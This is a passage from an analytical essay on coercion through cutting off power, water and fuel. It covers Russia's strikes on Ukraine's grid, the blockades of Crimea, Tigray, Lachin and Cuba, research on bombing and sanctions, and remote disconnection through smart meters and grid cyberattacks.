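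Russia had not secured this concession by December 2026, despite having both an invading army and a four-year campaign against the grid, so it is doubtful that the strikes alone would have secured it. But the invasion also gives Ukrainians a reason to resist, since many of them think their nation's survival depends on doing so. A country facing no invasion and a much smaller demand might give in to less damage.

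### Weapons and crews

Russia does not publish what the campaign costs or how many people work on it, but the attack of 3 November 2026 gives a basis for a rough estimate. Plausible average costs are $50,000 for a drone, $2 million for a cruise missile and $3 million for a ballistic missile.

| Weapon | Number launched | Assumed unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 289 | $50,000 | $14 million |
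| Cruise missiles | 59 | $2 million | $118 million |
| Ballistic missiles | 17 | $3 million | $51 million |

The weapons used that night would have cost about $183 million. One attack of this size every week for five months would cost roughly $4 billion, a few per cent of Russia's annual military spending. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on the strikes. Missile supply is a tighter limit, which is why a week's pause was useful to Russia.

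Launching the strike may have taken only about 280 to 630 people. A Tu-95 bomber has a crew of seven and can carry eight cruise missiles. If bombers launched all 59 and carried four to eight each, Russia needed 8 to 15 aircraft and 56 to 105 aircrew. Seventeen ballistic missiles would need nine mobile launchers, each with two missiles and a crew of three, or 27 people in total. In March 2025 RBC-Ukraine counted seven drone launch sites in operation and three new ones. If each site needs 20 to 50 people, which is a guess, the ten sites would need 200 to 500.

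In 2022 the investigative group Bellingcat identified about 30 military engineers who programmed the flight paths of Russia's cruise missiles. Others service the aircraft, guard the bases, study satellite images and choose the targets, so the force involved is probably at least several thousand, not counting the workers who build the weapons. A missile campaign can do without soldiers in the streets of Kyiv, but it depends on an air force and an arms industry that only a large state could maintain.

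## Blockades of fuel, water and roads, and the record of bombing and sanctions

A government that controls the upper end of a canal, or the only road into a region, can cut off the people at the other end with a dam or a checkpoint, without bombers and missile crews like Russia's. Ukraine used a dam to cut off water to Russian-occupied Crimea. Ethiopia and Azerbaijan besieged regions that they wanted back under their control. Since January 2026, the United States has kept most oil from reaching Cuba.

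### The North Crimean Canal, 2014–2022

The North Crimean Canal carries water from the Dnipro river in southern Ukraine to the dry plains of Crimea, and once supplied about 85% of the peninsula's fresh water. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The next month Ukraine closed the canal, at first citing unpaid bills, and later built a dam across the channel. Ukrainian officials said the water would return when Russia gave the peninsula back. Russia kept a large garrison in Crimea and Ukraine had no troops there, but Ukraine needed only canal staff and guards in territory it controlled to cut off the water.

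Farmers suffered most, because they had used most of the water. The irrigated area shrank from about 130,000 hectares in 2013 to about 14,000 in 2017. Towns had reservoirs and wells, so most households noticed little until the drought of 2020, when the authorities rationed tap water in Simferopol, the regional capital. Russia made no concessions. It drilled wells, laid pipes and budgeted about 48 billion roubles ($650 million) for Crimea's water.

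Crimeans also lost most of their electricity in November 2015, after saboteurs in southern Ukraine blew up the pylons. Ukraine then offered a new supply contract that described Crimea as part of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had the state polling company VTsIOM survey residents, and it reported that 93% would refuse the contract. A state poll in occupied territory is poor evidence of what people privately thought. Still, Russia gave up the electricity rather than accept that description of Crimea, and finished laying its own cables there in 2016.

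Russian troops reached the canal on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion, and blew up the dam two days later, ending a cutoff that had lasted nearly eight years. The cutoff may have given Russia one more reason to invade, but Russia also advanced on Kyiv, so its aims went far beyond water.

### The siege of Tigray, 2020–2022

War broke out in November 2020 between Ethiopia's federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ruled the northern region of Tigray. Tigray's roughly six million people lost phones, internet, electricity and banking almost at once. Federal troops, with Eritrean soldiers and militias from the neighbouring Amhara region, captured the Tigrayan capital, Mekelle, that month and lost it in June 2021.

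After withdrawing, they kept the region surrounded and let in very little fuel, cash, medicine or food. The United Nations called this a de facto humanitarian blockade. Its aid agencies wanted to send in about 100 lorries a day but for months managed roughly a tenth of that. No aid convoy arrived by road between mid-December 2021 and 1 April 2022. Researchers at Ghent University estimated that hundreds of thousands of civilians died from violence, hunger and lack of medical care during the war, though such estimates are very uncertain.

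The federal government wanted the TPLF to disarm and accept its authority. Instead, Tigrayan forces pushed south, partly to break the blockade, and by November 2021 they were within about 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa. Drone strikes and a federal counter-offensive drove them back. A truce in March 2022 let in more aid but collapsed in August. In October, federal and Eritrean troops captured the town of Shire and advanced on Mekelle.

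On 2 November 2022 the TPLF signed an agreement in Pretoria to disarm and recognise federal authority, and the government promised to restore services. Mekelle was back on the national grid about a month later. The siege must have left the Tigrayan army short of fuel and supplies, so it probably helped as a denial strategy. But the TPLF had held out through almost two years of siege and gave in only when it was losing the war.

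### The Lachin corridor, 2022–2023

Nagorno-Karabakh was an Armenian-populated enclave inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. A single road, the Lachin corridor, linked its people (about 120,000, according to local officials) to Armenia. On 12 December 2022, Azerbaijanis who described themselves as environmental protesters blocked the road. Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint there in April 2023 and from mid-June stopped almost all food and medicine, including most Red Cross deliveries. Gas and electricity supplies from Armenia, which crossed Azerbaijani-held land, also failed.

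Nearly 2,000 Russian peacekeepers were in the enclave under a 2020 ceasefire, with orders to keep the road open, but they didn't clear it. In February 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement, but the road stayed blocked.

The protesters first demanded access to the enclave's mines. By the summer, Azerbaijan wanted the enclave to dissolve its government and army. After nine months, the Karabakh leaders made one visible concession when they accepted a lorry of Russian aid from the Azerbaijani side, through the town of Aghdam. They had previously refused that route because they saw it as a step towards absorption into Azerbaijan.

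A week later, on 19 September, Azerbaijan attacked, and within about 24 hours the leaders agreed to disband their forces. Hunger and lack of fuel may have shortened the fighting. More than 100,000 people then fled to Armenia along the road Azerbaijan had reopened. Many had evidently not expected to be safe under Azerbaijani rule, so a promise to let food through was unlikely to win them over.

### Cuba's missing oil, 2026

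Cuba imported 13.7 million barrels of crude in 2025, 61% of it from Venezuela and 25% from Mexico, according to S&P Global's *Cuba faces fuel crunch as US policies squeeze oil imports* (2026). On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Venezuelan shipments stopped. Mexico stopped its shipments later that month under American pressure. On 29 January President Trump signed an order, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba*, that threatened tariffs on goods from any country supplying Cuba with oil, directly or through intermediaries.

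The tariff threat lasted only three weeks. Trump withdrew it on 20 February, after the Supreme Court ruled most such tariffs illegal, according to CiberCuba's *Trump eliminates tariffs against countries supplying oil to Cuba* (2026). The oil didn't return, because suppliers still feared other US action. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported on 21 February that the United States had already seized at least nine ships involved in carrying sanctioned oil. On 1 May Trump authorised penalties on foreign companies and banks that do business with Cuba's energy sector, and in June his government blacklisted the state oil company, CUPET, according to the law firm Steptoe.

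US Energy Secretary Chris Wright denied in March that there was a blockade of Cuba, S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2026) reported. But Coast Guard cutters patrol the waters around the island, and in early September a tactical team boarded the M/V *Grace*, a ship carrying fuel there (Jamaica Observer's *US Coast Guard intercepts ship carrying fuel to Cuba* (2026)). By October the United States had also intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel worth nearly $3 million in total, according to CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba*. These averaged about $33,000 each, so by then it was stopping quite small shipments.

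The cutoff has never been complete. Energy Connects' *Russia Testing US Energy Blockade of Cuba With Second Oil Tanker* reported that on 30 March the United States let through a Russian tanker with 100,000 tonnes of crude, the first major delivery in more than three months. That would replace a little under three weeks of imports at the 2025 rate.

The cutoff is also partly selective, because Washington lets American firms sell fuel to private Cuban businesses but not to the state. MarineLink's *US Fuel Exports to Cuba Spur Chaotic Black Market* (2026) puts these sales at 900,000 barrels between February and May, enough to meet the country's needs for about nine days. When the grid collapsed one night in August, a few Havana restaurants kept their lights on with imported fuel. State buses stopped running, and a taxi ride cost 1,000 pesos where the bus had cost 2. Black-market petrol peaked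 at $38 a gallon, in a country where the average state salary is about $10 a month.

The exemption rewards private ownership, but the United States has few ways of checking who uses the fuel. Jorge Piñon, an energy specialist at the University of Texas, told reporters that "there's no monitoring of whether people follow through". To monitor this properly, American inspectors would need access to Cuban warehouses and petrol stations.

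The damage in Cuba has been severe. The national grid collapsed partly or completely at least six times between January and September (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo*). In May the energy minister said oil reserves had "run out", and protests broke out in Havana (Rahn, 2026, *Cuba's power grid 'critical' as US blocks fuel shipments*). A Turkish ship that had supplied 63 megawatts of electricity left on 2 November, when some blackouts were lasting up to three days (Fonseca, 2026, *Cuba Loses Turkish Power Ship Amid Blackouts*).

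Gordon (2026), in *Siege Warfare by Other Means*, argues that the Cuban government could not have substantially reduced the harm. That probably goes too far, since Cuba had underinvested in its power stations for years before 2026, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained* points out. But that underinvestment doesn't explain why crude deliveries fell to zero in January.

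### What Cuba has conceded so far

The American demand is large and vague. Under the January order, Trump could ease the pressure if Cuba took "significant steps" and aligned "sufficiently" with the United States on security and foreign policy, but nobody in Havana could tell how much would be enough. Other officials have talked of liberalising the economy and removing President Miguel Díaz-Canel. *Secret U.S.-Cuba Energy Deal Could Have Solved Crisis, But Was Thwarted* (Castillo, 2026) reports that a single source told the Miami Herald that Washington had privately considered a more specific deal early in the year: American oil in return for privatising CUPET and removing Díaz-Canel.

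Cuba did change its economic policy. In February it let private businesses import fuel for their own use, and in June the Communist Party and the National Assembly approved 176 measures, including private banks, more freedom to hire staff and investment by Cubans abroad. Rodríguez (2026), in *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, calls them the biggest economic shift since the revolution and notes that they match some American demands. The foreign minister insisted that they had nothing to do with the United States, but he would have said so even if they did. A government without fuel also has its own reasons to let private firms import it. The blockade probably hastened the reforms, but Cuba probably did not make them in exchange for oil.

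Washington did not reward the measures, and it announced some of its new sanctions after Cuba had approved them. The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships* (2026) reported another round on 5 November, against two Cubans, six companies and two ships. For a government deciding whether to concede more, this raises s, the chance of being cut off even after complying.

The blockade was still in force in early December, after eleven months. *Cuba reveals its red line for a deal with Trump* (O'Connor, 2026) reported outages of up to 20 hours and no agreement. Cuba's ambassador to the United Nations said his country would discuss everything, including political reform, if the United States treated it as a sovereign equal. An American official said Washington wanted "a fundamental change". Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said in August that he was in no hurry and spoke of an irreversible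 change by 2028. After the midterm elections, Trump said he would "certainly consider" military force (O'Connor, *Can Cuba Survive Two More Years of Trump?*).

| Cutoff | Length | Conceded before a ground offensive | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Crimean Canal | Almost 8 years | Nothing | Russian troops blew up the dam |
| Tigray | 2 years | No disarmament | Federal and Eritrean offensive, then a peace agreement |
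| Lachin corridor | 9 months | Aid through Aghdam | Azerbaijani offensive lasting one day |
| Cuba | 11 months so far | Economic reforms, perhaps for other reasons | Still in force |

Ground fighting ended the first three cutoffs, although in Crimea the target's army attacked. Cuba comes closest to pressure without ground forces, because the United States has not invaded and relies on ships, banks and legal threats. The Crimean canal cutoff was similar until 2022. But the Cuban cutoff began with a raid by American troops on Cuba's main supplier.

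### Bombing campaigns

Four cases are too few to show how often this kind of pressure works. In *Bombing to Win*, Pape examined 33 strategic air campaigns between 1917 and 1991, five of them in detail. Punishment rarely worked, and targets were especially unlikely to give up homeland territory, which is what Russia demands of Ukraine. When bombing did bring concessions, it usually worked by denial.

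Vietnam offers a useful comparison because the United States bombed the same country twice with different results. From 1965 to 1968 it wrecked most of North Vietnam's modern industry and power stations but won no substantial concessions. When it bombed again in 1972, North Vietnam made concessions in the peace talks. Pape's explanation is that the guerrilla war the North supported in the 1960s needed few supplies, while the tanks and artillery it was using in 1972 depended on fuel and ammunition. The American demands had also shrunk by 1972, so the change in military vulnerability may not fully explain the different results.

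In June 1952, during the Korean War, American aircraft bombed North Korea's hydroelectric plants and knocked out about 90% of the country's electricity for around two weeks. American commanders hoped this would speed up the armistice talks, but the armistice came thirteen months later.

In *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter (2001) tested such claims statistically, using attempts at air coercion from 1917 to 1999. They estimated how each of several conditions affected the chance of success, holding the others constant. Targets were more likely to give in when their armed forces were vulnerable, but the vulnerability of their civilians made no detectable difference. Demands for a change of leadership made success less likely. The sample has only about fifty cases, and Horowitz and Reiter had to judge how vulnerable each target was, so they could have missed a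 modest effect of civilian suffering.

A further problem is that air forces bomb the opponents who are hardest to persuade. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem for South Vietnam. An American computer program gave each hamlet a security score and rounded it to a letter grade. Planners saw only the grade, and sent more aircraft against hamlets with worse grades. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore get different grades and very different amounts of bombing, more or less by chance. The hamlets that were bombed more became more likely to support the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The bombing punished villagers regardless of what they did individually, so in the terms used earlier, r and s were about equal.

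Kosovo is the best case for punishment from the air. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and on one night in May it cut off electricity to about 70% of Serbia with bombs that scattered conducting fibres over power lines and switchyards. In June President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo, although NATO had not sent in ground troops. Stephen Hosmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 2001 that Milošević settled mainly because he feared much heavier bombing of Serbia's infrastructure. Others give more weight to Russia's loss of patience with him, NATO's talk of an invasion and the Kosovo Albanian guerrillas fighting his army. NATO also demanded withdrawal from only one province, and its final terms were milder than those he had rejected before the war.

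### Do economic sanctions work 5% or 35% of the time?

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the standard count of sanctions successes in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. The 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914, of which they judged 40, about 35%, successful. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Two scores of 3 were enough, so a case could count as a success even if the sanctions were not decisive and the target did not meet every demand.

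Pape went through the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |
| Force, direct or indirect, decided the outcome | 18 |
| No evidence that the target conceded | 8 |
| Not economic sanctions for a political goal, such as trade disputes | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |

Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of just over 4%. Some of the gap comes from disagreements over what happened, as in the eight cases where Pape found no concession, but most of it comes from the different questions each side asked. Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped, often alongside military pressure. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force, so he credited them only if no other explanation of the outcome was more convincing. Elliott made much the same point in her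 1998 reply and argued that governments rarely use sanctions alone.

Pape's question is more relevant to pressure without ground forces, but his method may be too strict. When a country invades after imposing sanctions, we can't know whether the sanctions would have worked with more time. If we credited sanctions in all 18 cases that Pape attributed to force, the number of successes would rise to 23 of 115, or 20%. Sanctions alone probably succeed between 4% and 20% of the time, nearer 4%.

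A third edition in 2007, written with Barbara Oegg, extended the list to 204 cases and found 70 successes, again about a third. Most of these cases involved cuts in aid, trade or finance. Few governments faced anything as severe as Cuba's loss of oil, so the percentages are only a loose guide to what cutting off fuel or electricity would achieve.

### The cases that worked

Some fuel cutoffs have succeeded quickly. In November 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal. Egypt blocked the canal and Syrian saboteurs damaged a pipeline, which left Britain short of oil. The United States refused to send emergency oil from the Americas or support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, which it announced on 3 December that it would do.

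At the start of January 1986, South Africa began slowing traffic at its border with Lesotho, a small country it surrounds, and food and petrol ran short. It wanted Lesotho to expel members of the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. Within three weeks, Lesotho's army overthrew the prime minister. The new rulers flew out dozens of ANC members, and South Africa reopened the border. The pressure wasn't purely economic, because gunmen widely believed to be South African had killed nine people in Lesotho's capital the previous December.

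These cases had several things in common that the four longer cutoffs mostly lacked. One was limited demands, which keep B low in the condition for complying. Britain had to abandon an expedition, and Lesotho had to send away some foreigners. The TPLF, the Karabakh leadership and the Cuban Communist Party, by contrast, all faced demands that would have ended their power. Hufbauer and colleagues' 2007 figures also show that sanctions succeeded more often when their goals were modest, in 22 of 43 cases (51%) compared with 48 of the other 161 (30%).

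In Britain and Lesotho, someone also had the authority to concede. The British cabinet could recall its troops, and when Lesotho's prime minister resisted, the army could remove him and then comply. Crimea's farmers had no authority to hand over the peninsula. Cuba's leaders can legally agree to almost anything, but Averre notes that power there rests with party officials, generals and intelligence chiefs, and that no organised opposition is ready to take over and make a deal.

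Britain could be confident that the oil would flow once it withdrew from Egypt, because the Americans were allies who wanted Britain to recover. Enemies find such promises harder to believe. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that very powerful states often fail to coerce weak ones because the weak state expects that giving in will invite another demand. Cuba's experience in June fits that argument well.

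Finally, Qatar had other suppliers who could help in time, unlike Britain and Lesotho. When Saudi Arabia and three allies closed their borders and airspace to it in June 2017 and issued 13 demands, Turkey and Iran sent food within days. The blockade ended in January 2021, although Qatar had not met the main demands. Cuba falls between these cases. China and Russia have been trying to help, according to *Could China and Russia Rescue Cuba's Regime?* (Santos 2026), and solar panels now supply some of Cuba's power, but it is still desperately short of fuel.

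Statistical evidence supports the importance of limited demands. The evidence for the other conditions is mostly case histories, and the conditions tend to occur together. A coercer who asks a dependent ally for something small will usually meet all of them, so we can't say how much each one matters.

### Threats that never become outages

A list of actual cutoffs makes coercion look weaker than it is. If a threat to cut off fuel works, the fuel keeps flowing and nobody records an outage. The people who refuse and then suffer the cutoff are the most stubborn or the least convinced by the threat.

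A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a state privately threatens 100 opponents with a cutoff and 40 give in at once. Of the 60 who refuse, it cuts off 30, and 6 of those later concede. A researcher who studies only the cutoffs finds 6 successes in 30, or 20%, but the threats and cutoffs together succeeded against 46 of the 100 opponents, or 46%.

One remedy is to count threats as well, as T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and colleagues have done for sanctions. Their TIES dataset covers more than 1,400 episodes between 1945 and 2005, including threats that no government carried out. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Daniel Drezner (2003) studied American threats, often over trade rules, and found that many disputes ended before any sanctions began, and that the targets in those disputes conceded more than those that held out until sanctions came. So the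 objection holds for sanctions, but changing a tariff to avoid losing exports is a far smaller concession than giving up territory or replacing a country's leaders.

Counting threats still misses the private ones. In the example, if half of the 40 early concessions never became public, the researcher would know of 26 successes in 80 cases, or 32.5%. If the state also hid the 30 threats it never carried out, the known record would be 26 successes in 50 cases, or 52%, which is higher than the true rate. Including the secret cases would therefore not necessarily make coercion look more successful.

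Statisticians can adjust for how targets come to suffer a cutoff, but they need a factor that affects whether the coercer acts and not whether the target gives in. Such factors are rare in international politics, and the results depend heavily on which one is chosen. Archival research is more reliable but much slower. Historians know how closely American oil was tied to Britain's withdrawal from Suez because both governments eventually opened their papers. Nobody seems to have compiled a list like TIES for threats to cut off power, water or fuel, so how often those threats succeed in private is largely unknown.

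## Switching off power and water remotely, for everyone or for chosen targets

Blockades like those of Tigray and Nagorno-Karabakh hit nearly everyone in a territory. An electricity company, by contrast, can black out a region from its control room or, if it has installed meters with remote switches, a single flat. Targeting individual homes could spare people who obey, which a siege can't do. Hackers can reach some of the same switches, but the blackouts they have caused so far have been short.

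### From a region to a single home

Large substations bring power into a city and supply smaller ones. Each smaller substation has several feeders, lines that each serve a few streets or a village. Operators can often switch off a substation or a feeder remotely, but everyone on it loses power together.

A smart meter sends a home's readings to the energy supplier, and in many countries it also contains a switch that lets the supplier cut off that home's power remotely.

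Great Britain had 40 million smart gas and electricity meters at the end of June 2026, and 92% of them were communicating with the supplier, according to the government's *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026). About 71% of homes, or roughly 20 million, had a communicating smart electricity meter. The government doesn't publish a count of remote switches, but the British technical standard requires one in nearly every household electricity meter, so suppliers can probably disconnect close to 20 million homes without a visit.

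India had 72.4 million smart meters on the same date, according to a ministerial answer to parliament reported in T&D India's *India’s smart meter population at 7.24 crore* (2026). That total includes meters that measure whole feeders and transformers. The main government scheme has approved 5.5 million of those, and even if utilities had installed them all, about 67 million meters would be serving individual customers. The Indian standard calls for a disconnection switch in household meters. In December 2025, 16 million meters were already working in prepaid mode, in which the power can go off when the credit runs out, according to Free Press Journal's *India Installs 4.93 Crore Smart Meters* (2025).

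### A warning about the off switch

The Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010) that smart meters with remote off switches were creating a new way to black out a country. Energy companies wanted the switch mainly to move customers who didn't pay to prepayment without court orders and home visits. But an attacker who took over the meters' control system could cut power to tens of millions of homes and lock the companies out. Electricians would have to bypass the meters one at a time, and some homes might wait weeks. People would die of cold, of failed medical equipment, or of electrocution while trying to restore their own power.

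Britain planned to route all commands to meters through one central body. Anderson and Fuloria also noted that a future government might use this body to cut off power in the early evening to families that missed an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat of this.

Their main proposal came from the control of nuclear weapons, where no single officer should be able to fire, but the authority to fire has to survive an attack. With meters, somebody has to be able to turn the power back on. If one energy company lost control of its meters, another could take them over, but only with the agreement of a third company or the regulator, so that an intruder couldn't use the rescue procedure to spread the attack. They also suggested limiting the number of meters taken over to a few thousand a day. But at 5,000 a day, rescuing a company's four million customers would take 800 days,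 so someone would need the authority to lift the limit in an emergency.

Some of their other ideas would make the switch less dangerous. A meter could give 14 days' notice before moving a customer to prepayment, and hold a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a typical British home for two or three days. During a shortage, suppliers could raise the price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting people off.

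Britain has since adopted something close to shared control. In a 2016 article, Ian Levy, then technical director of its National Cyber Security Centre, explained that a supplier's command to disconnect a home must also pass through a separate communications company, which adds its own approval and holds back unusually large batches of commands. The Netherlands went further and left the remote switch out of its later meters. Nobody has publicly documented a mass disconnection by hackers in either country.

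The British safeguards make it much harder for one intruder or disgruntled employee to disconnect millions of homes, but they would do little to restrain a government that can legally give orders to both the suppliers and the communications company.

### Solar plants and their makers

An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use. Manufacturers often keep an internet connection to their inverters to monitor and update them. This connection may also let a company abroad switch off equipment it has already sold.

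In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a notice that they were not approved for use there. Another firm, Sol-Ark, held the rights to sell Deye's inverters in the country. Deye attributed the shutdown to an automatic authorisation check. Whatever the cause, the manufacturer's software had disabled some customers' inverters while others kept running.

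A household connected to the grid still has electricity when its solar inverter stops, so switching off one inverter is a weak threat unless the owner lives off-grid or sells power for a living. Switching off many at once could harm everyone on the grid. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, an industry association, estimated that the danger begins at about 3 GW of solar capacity and found that more than a dozen manufacturers could each control at least that much in Europe. Lithuania has barred Chinese companies from remotely controlling its larger solar and wind plants.

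### Why water is harder to cut house by house

Most homes have a water valve that somebody has to turn by hand, often under a cover in the pavement. Smart water meters usually only measure water use, because a motorised valve would drain their small batteries, add to the cost and eventually jam. Some prepaid water meters contain such a valve, but they are much rarer than electricity meters with a switch.

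A water company can stop its pumps or close a large main remotely, but this cuts off a whole district, including its fire hydrants. The effect is delayed because water already in tanks and pipes keeps flowing for a while and residents fill their baths. Once the pressure drops, contaminated groundwater can seep in through leaks, so restoring the supply may require flushing the pipes and telling people to boil their water.

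When Detroit disconnected more than 30,000 households over unpaid water bills in 2014, it had to send contractors from house to house. Since 1999, British law has forbidden water companies from disconnecting homes for debt.

### How long hackers have kept the power off

On 23 December 2015, Russian hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity distributors within about half an hour and cut off 225,000 customers. One of the three, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The company counted about 80,000 customers without power. Staff restored service by operating the equipment by hand.

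The blackout of December 2016 hit northern Kyiv just before midnight and cut 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption. *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev* (IBTimes UK) reported that engineers switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about 75. A month later, the grid operator, Ukrenergo, confirmed that a cyberattack had caused the blackout, according to *Ukraine's power outage was a cyber attack* (Polityuk, Vukmanovic and Jewkes, 2017).

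On 10 October 2022, the day Russia began its mass missile strikes on the grid, hackers from Russian military intelligence also cut power in one Ukrainian city. Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* reports that the outage lasted between 90 minutes and two hours. The security company Mandiant, which investigated, has not named the city or said how many people lost power. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers disrupted Ukrainian electrical grid last year* (2023) reported that Mandiant found too little evidence to link the attack to the missiles. Mandiant's chief analyst thought the hackers wanted to add to the psychological toll of the war.

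The cyberattack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 came during snowstorms and hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, but no customers lost power or heat. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. Even if they had all stopped, the national grid would have stayed stable, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team. The hackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that heats nearly half a million customers' homes, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed eight months later that they had stopped a steam turbine at a smaller plant, where staff responded quickly and kept heat flowing to its 50,000 residents.

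| Attack | Who lost service | For how long | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 customers | Several hours | Manual operation |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | A fifth of night-time demand | About 75 minutes | Manual operation |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Part of one city, number unknown | 90 minutes to 2 hours | Not public |
| Poland, December 2025 | No customers | None | Staff kept heat flowing |
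| Missiles and drones, Ukraine, 2024 | Much of the country | Up to 12 hours or more a day, for months | Repairs, imports and new equipment |

The hackers who cut power in Kyiv in 2016 withheld at most 250 megawatt-hours (200 megawatts for an hour and a quarter). The 9 gigawatts of generating capacity that Russia destroyed in 2024 could have produced that much in 100 seconds. The difference is mainly because the hackers opened switches, which engineers could close again, while missiles burnt out transformers and turbines. Chris Sistrunk of Mandiant made the same comparison about October 2022, when substations switched off by hackers were back within hours and those hit by missiles were not.

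Attacks on water systems have had even smaller effects. In December 2023, hackers hostile to Israel disabled Israeli-made equipment at a small water scheme in the west of Ireland, leaving about 180 homes without water for two days. The next month, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, but residents kept their supply.

This record is incomplete because companies and governments keep some attacks secret. Hackers might also one day do lasting physical damage to a large grid. The known attacks provide little evidence about coercion, because none of the hackers made a demand that the people affected could have met.

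### What happened to the lights in Caracas

During the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power. President Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have", and many news organisations reported a cyberattack. A cyberattack is possible, but there is better public evidence that gunfire and explosives caused the outage.

Photographs and videos show serious damage at three or more substations, including bullet holes, leaking oil and burnt equipment, according to CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026). The monitoring group Airwars confirmed the locations. Grid specialists who saw the footage told CyberScoop that the damage could explain the outages without any hacking. The blackout also seems to have been smaller than early reports suggested. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights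 advocate, said her team in the country had seen no widespread blackout. A few areas lost power for minutes, which would fit a cyberattack, and others for a couple of hours, which would fit broken equipment.

American officials have confirmed that hackers took part in the raid that captured Venezuela's Maduro, but not that the hackers turned off the power. US Cyber Command said its staff integrated "cyber effects and intelligence" into the operation. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited the agency's cyber operators with the intelligence that located Maduro (Matishak 2026, *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*). RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* describes the results of the cyber operations as fundamentally ambiguous.

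The blackout didn't coerce anyone. It may have helped soldiers reach the man they had come to capture, which is brute force in Schelling's sense.

### Why it matters who loses power

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that armies that attack civilians indiscriminately often end up with more enemies because violence can make people obey only if obeying protects them. When soldiers burn a village because guerrillas passed through it, the family that informed on the guerrillas loses its house along with the family that fed them. Staying neutral no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining the guerrillas, who are armed, may be safer. Selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they did, gives their neighbours a reason to obey.

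Armies often use indiscriminate violence because they don't know whom to punish. They depend on local people to denounce their neighbours, and people do so only where the army can protect them from revenge. Kalyvas tested this on killings in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the German occupation in the Second World War. Killings of selected individuals were concentrated where one side was dominant but not in full control. Where the two sides were equally strong, informers kept quiet and there were few such killings.

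Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) presents evidence that seems to contradict Kalyvas. It compares Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled more or less at random with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24% more in the shelled villages. The shelling may have frightened people into pressing the insurgents to leave, but it may also have killed fighters or disrupted their supplies, which would be incapacitation. Kalyvas accepts that indiscriminate violence can work when the other side is too weak to protect anyone.

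Like burning the village, blacking out a whole district makes r and s equal in the condition for complying. But Kalyvas's prediction that people will join the other side fits cutoffs less well. A family without electricity usually has less to fear than one whose village is about to be burned, and rebels can't do much to protect it from a blackout. His theory therefore gives good reason to expect that blanket cutoffs won't produce obedience, but less reason to expect that they will lead people to join the rebels.

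Remote switches solve only part of the problem Kalyvas describes. They make it easy to punish one household and spare the next, but the authorities still have to find out which household to punish.

### Cutoffs aimed at one household or one camp

Debt collection shows that selective cutoffs can work. In Detroit, the water department said that more than half of the households it disconnected paid or agreed to a payment plan within a day or two. The demand was limited, and the department knew who had paid and had good reason to restore their service. A prepaid meter automates this process. Still, some families couldn't pay and went without water.

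Los Angeles has used utility cutoffs to enforce a rule unrelated to unpaid bills. In August 2020, Mayor Eric Garcetti announced that the city would cut off water and electricity at houses that repeatedly held large parties during the coronavirus pandemic. Two weeks later, after police had visited and given warnings, he had the city-owned utility disconnect a Hollywood Hills house where several TikTok celebrities lived. At the end of the month, the city attorney also charged two of the residents with offences that carried up to a year in jail, so even if the parties stopped, that can't be attributed to the cutoff alone. The city also needed police to find out who was breaking the rule, because the utility couldn't tell from its own equipment.

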